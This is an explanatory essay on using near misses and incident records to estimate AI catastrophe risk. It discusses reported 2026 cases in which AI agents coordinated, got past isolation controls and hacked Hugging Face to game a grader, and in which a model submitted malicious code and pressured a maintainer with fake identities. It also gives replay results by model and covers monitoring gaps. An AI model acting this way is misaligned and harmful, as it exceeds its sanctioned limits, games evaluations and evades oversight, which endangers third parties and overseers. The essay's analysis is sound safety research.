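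Several teams could also model the same risk separately. Jackson and colleagues suggest that agreement about which safeguard works best may matter more for decisions than agreement about the total damage. If one team expects $10 million in yearly losses and another expects $100 million, both may still find that faster software updates would prevent more damage than staff training. Both could be wrong about this, though, if they relied on the same mistaken experts.

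Testing individual steps in the real world is the most informative check. Murray and colleagues hope to record their predictions before trials that measure uplift, then compare them with the results. For example, if their model predicted that AI would raise novices' chance of breaking into a test network from 20% to 40%, and the trial found 22%, they would have to revise that step and perhaps others that relied on the same reasoning. Real attacks are harder to use as tests because AI systems and attackers' methods keep changing at the same time.

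A model that passes such a test can also become outdated. The workshop's participants recommended listing the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for them, and revising the model when one fails. A new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system would be a reason to revise it. SaferAI's baseline assumes attackers who get no useful help from AI. As more attackers use AI, researchers will find it harder to observe what attacks would look like without it.

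## Near misses and smaller incidents as partial outcomes

In January 2015, a winter storm cut both high-voltage lines to the Pilgrim nuclear power plant in Massachusetts, and the reactor shut down automatically. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2017) discusses this case. Losing outside power is the first step in a sequence that can end in a core meltdown, so the event provides some information about meltdowns even though none occurred.

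### Which barriers were left

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission studies near misses at nuclear plants in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which it began in 1979 after the review group that criticised the Reactor Safety Study called for more use of operating experience. An analyst takes what happened as given, lists the remaining barriers against core damage, and calculates the chance that they would have failed too. An event is classed as a precursor if that chance was at least 1 in a million, and as a significant precursor if it was at least 1 in 1,000.

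The plant in the earlier event tree has two backup generators that each fail one time in 50. Suppose the grid goes down and generator A doesn't start, but generator B does, and nothing worse happens. After A failed, the remaining barriers were generator B and the staff's attempt to restore power before the core overheats, which fails one time in ten.

P(core damage | grid and generator A failed) = 1/50 × 1/10 = 1/500

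This is a significant precursor. The true figure may be higher, because whatever stopped A might also have affected B. For example, a storm that brings down power lines can also block the roads that repair crews need. If such shared causes raise the two chances to 1 in 10 and 1 in 5, the combined chance is 1 in 50.

Each near miss can then count as a fraction of an accident. Suppose a group of plants has 25 events like the first one in 1,000 reactor-years. Together they amount to 25/500, or 0.05, of a meltdown, a rate of 5 in 100,000 per reactor-year. If the analyst knew only that no core had melted, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 3 in 1,000, 60 times higher. The extra precision comes from the failure rates of generators and repair crews, which engineers can estimate by counting failures at many plants.

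### How a past event could have been worse

Woo's counterfactual disaster analysis applies the same idea to events for which nobody has drawn a fault tree. Woo asks what change would have pushed a past event towards disaster, and how likely that change was. The analyst then lists alternative outcomes for each event, with a loss and a probability for each outcome.

A wildfire in the hills east of San Francisco Bay in 1991 destroyed more than 3,800 homes and killed 25 people. Firefighters contained it only when the wind changed. Woo estimates that the wind had a few percent chance of lasting another half-day, a figure that decades of weather records can support. Suppose the chance was 3%, and the insured loss would then have been $10 billion instead of $2.7 billion. The expected loss is about $2.9 billion, barely more than the actual loss. But an insurer that wants to survive the worst case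 needs almost four times the reserves that would cover the actual loss.

Other probabilities have much less evidence behind them. In December 1994 hijackers seized an airliner and planned to destroy the Eiffel Tower with it. French commandos stormed the plane after an informant revealed the plan. Woo estimates that the informant had at least a 10% chance of failing, and argues that a successful attack would have changed the rules for dealing with hijackers more than six years before the attacks of September 2001. The 10% is a judgement, with no records of similar informants to support it. Hindsight also makes this example look easier to pick out than it was. An analyst in 1995 would have had to consider hundreds of failed plots, each with many possible endings, without knowing which one would matter.

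The method can also help justify a precaution that seems wasted. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated many people from around a volcano, but the major eruption they feared did not come. Critics called the evacuation unnecessary. A later study estimated how likely the eruption had been, given the evidence at the time, and concluded that the danger had justified the evacuation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

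In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on a set of hacking exercises, intending each agent to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how an automatic grader would score them, so that they could fool it.

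OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. Over the following week, they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Most of the barriers failed. The agents got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and apart from one another. OpenAI was not running its usual monitoring of models' reasoning on these tests. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what it meant. A security alert finally worked on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran commands at Hugging Face. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

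By the time of the alert, the attack on Hugging Face had already died down. METR does not know why so many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Someone applying Woo's method would ask what would have happened if those runs had continued, and if the agents had had a different aim, since agents trying to get a passing grade had little reason to destroy anything. Nobody can say how likely either change was, so the calculation that gave 1 in 500 for the nuclear plant can't be done for this attack.

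The incident is strong evidence that agents can defeat several safeguards in a row and organise themselves in large numbers. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would pursue a destructive goal or resist an attempt to stop them. Some agents refused to take part, and OpenAI quotes one that rejected a plan to email a dataset's owner. Evidence about the size of the damage comes mainly from OpenAI's account. Greenblatt (2026), one of the outside investigators, notes in a summary of the METR report that the investigation did not cover the extent of the compromise or the effectiveness of safeguards.

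### An attack on a real software project

In the same month, AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately left internet access on and turned the developers' safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Nine of those runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it.

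Most of the barriers that held here were people. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that the margin had been narrow in several cases and had depended on human vigilance.

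An analyst could try to treat this as a precursor. If maintainers accepted 1 in 20 such submissions, and nobody noticed the malicious code in time in 1 in 5 of those, the chance of harm to the project's users would have been 1 in 100. But both rates are invented. Engineers can measure how often a generator fails by starting it hundreds of times, whereas a similar test of maintainers would mean deceiving real people. The results would also go out of date as models became more persuasive.

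The software developer Simon Willison found the behaviour "entirely unsurprising", given the open internet connection and the missing filters. Those conditions are a good reason not to treat 9 out of 43, or 21%, as a rate for ordinary use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the exercise look impossible to complete within its limits, although the model misbehaved in other runs where it had everything it needed. One agent also left public messages for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found them and reused its accounts. The runs therefore did not meet the condition that one case must not affect another, which is reasonable for families reported to a hotline.

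### Running the same model again

Testers can restore the situation an AI model was in, change one thing and let the model continue, as many times as they like, to see whether the change affects what it does. No comparable test is possible with a judge, who can't return to the morning of a hearing with no memory of it and decide again with one fact in the file changed.

Järviniemi and colleagues did this with the Mythos 5 incident. During long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done. They took the summary just before the model submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, while a simulator without internet access generated the responses. In separate runs, they asked the model directly whether an attack would harm anyone.

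With about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. Yet it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. Only a section explicitly telling it not to attack greatly reduced the attacks, to 3 of 25 runs. This suggests that better information about the target would not have prevented the incident, but a clear prohibition probably would have.

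The researchers also wrote 100 new simulated scenarios to see how other models would behave. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main explanation it gave in its reasoning when it did not.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
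| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters for judging near misses. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5 mostly gave up because the attack was difficult, so it might well attack where the obstacles are smaller. The scores of the newer Anthropic models are also hard to interpret, because those models more often suspected that their alignment was being tested. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the responses it received were fabricated, and it may act differently when they are real.

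OpenAI tried changing the safeguards instead of the information. In a new test based on the exercises behind the Hugging Face attack, the software and instructions that surround a model in ChatGPT could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. This second result may overstate how well the monitoring works, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the incident.

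Replays show what a model would do, but not what harm would follow. In AISI's experiments, the simulator wrote the maintainer's replies, so the results could not show how often a real maintainer would have accepted the code, which is the rate needed for precursor analysis. Outsiders also need access to the model to run replays. METR could not replay the Hugging Face attack with the model mainly responsible because OpenAI had deactivated it.

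### Incidents that never enter the record

Incident records have selective labels of their own. An incident appears in them only if somebody notices it and then reports it:

recorded incidents = actual incidents × share noticed × share of those reported

If 100 incidents occur in a year, and people notice 30% of them and report half of those, the record contains 15. If better monitoring raises the share noticed to 60% the next year, the record will contain 30, although nothing has become more dangerous.

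Both shares can be low. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had not detected the activity. Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the scan missed a fourth case, from January, because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

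Ecologists' method for estimating how many animals two surveys both missed can also be applied to incidents. Suppose one search finds 40 incidents and another finds 50, with 20 in common. The second search found half of the first search's incidents. If it found half of all incidents, there are about 100, and both searches missed 30 of them. Anthropic's wide search found all four known incidents, which by this logic suggests that few remain. But the method assumes that the searches are independent. Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the wide search, and both that search and the earlier one relied on AI to recognise trouble, so both could miss the same incident because it looked harmless.

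Whether people notice an incident also depends on how the model behaves. An agent's use of an anonymity network triggered AISI's alert, and a less conspicuous agent might have continued for longer. AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. If more capable models leave fewer traces, the number of recorded incidents could fall while the danger grows.

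### The missing denominator

Even with a complete count of incidents, an analyst needs a denominator, the number of opportunities for harm, to calculate a rate. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, points out that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, people may be reporting more, or companies may be using twice as much AI. Without the denominator, the analyst can't tell these explanations apart. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators know how many miles they have driven.

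Elsewhere, it may not be obvious which denominator to use. Santoro describes three for AI in hospitals: every output a model produces, every decision in which a clinician responds to an output, and every patient visit in which AI plays any part. Suppose that in one year a hospital's AI produces a million outputs, informs 50,000 decisions and plays a part in 10,000 visits, and 20 patients come to harm. The rate of harm is then 1 in 50,000 outputs, 1 in 2,500 decisions or 1 in 500 visits.

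The Hugging Face attack has the same difficulty. The 700 attackers were about 2% of OpenAI's agents if it launched 30,000, and 58% of the agents that used the message board. But since the agents recruited one another there, an analyst could reasonably count the whole attack as one event in one batch of tests.

New laws will improve the count of harms more than the denominator. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track and report serious incidents, which it defines mainly by their consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident". Under that law, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model to get around its developer's controls can count even if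 nobody is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it.

| What an analyst needs | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that kill or injure people | Serious ones | Those with certain causes |
| Near misses that hurt nobody | Mostly not | Some cases of a model deceiving its developer |
| Incidents that nobody noticed | No | No |
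| Number of runs in which one could have happened | No | No |

The attack on the software project would probably fall outside both definitions, because it injured nobody and the model deceived strangers rather than its developer. The public knows that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions of some kind in 9 of its 43 runs only because AISI chose to publish the counts. Requiring companies to report near misses, along with the number of comparable runs, would supply most of the missing information with little extra work, since companies already keep transcripts of many tests.

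### Do small incidents and catastrophes share causes?

Counting small incidents helps estimate the risk of catastrophe only if they share causes with catastrophes. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, made an influential version of this assumption in 1931. He proposed that for every major injury at work there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that injure nobody. If the same carelessness causes all of them, a company that prevents the small accidents will prevent the large ones too.

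The Deepwater Horizon oil rig is a well-known counterexample. In April 2010, managers visited it to celebrate seven years without an injury serious enough to keep anyone off work. It exploded that day and killed 11 people. A crew can be good at avoiding falls without being good at controlling the pressure in an oil well.

Some evidence suggests that the AI incidents of 2026 had shared causes. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. Some of AISI's runs also seemed impossible to complete within the rules. In both cases, the models kept trying after they had run out of permitted approaches. Minor misconduct by OpenAI's agents also preceded the serious misconduct. Agents were leaving one another notes through the same software service in May, and attempts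 to probe the limits of their tools became more common during the training of a model that contributed to the one behind the attack. Investigating those signs as precursors might have prevented the July break-in.

But mild misconduct does not reliably predict serious misconduct. In the 100 scenarios that Järviniemi and colleagues wrote, all eight models often took the first step of investigating an outsider's project, yet the share of runs in which they tried to deliver malicious code ranged from 0% to 60%. An analyst who counted only first steps would have had little warning of how much Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 differed.

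The gap could be wider for a catastrophe. Greenblatt reports that the agents at Hugging Face only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. A patient system that was motivated to deceive its developers would have good reason to avoid small incidents altogether. Suppose a developer eliminates 98% of small incidents. If all of the catastrophic risk comes from the same causes, that risk also falls by 98%. If only a tenth of it does, the risk falls by less than 10%, but the incident record looks just as good.

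To tell which is closer to the truth, investigators need to know why incidents happen as well as how many there are. METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the worst ones. If an agent broke into a system because training had rewarded it for finishing tasks by any means, blocking that route will not stop it from looking for another.
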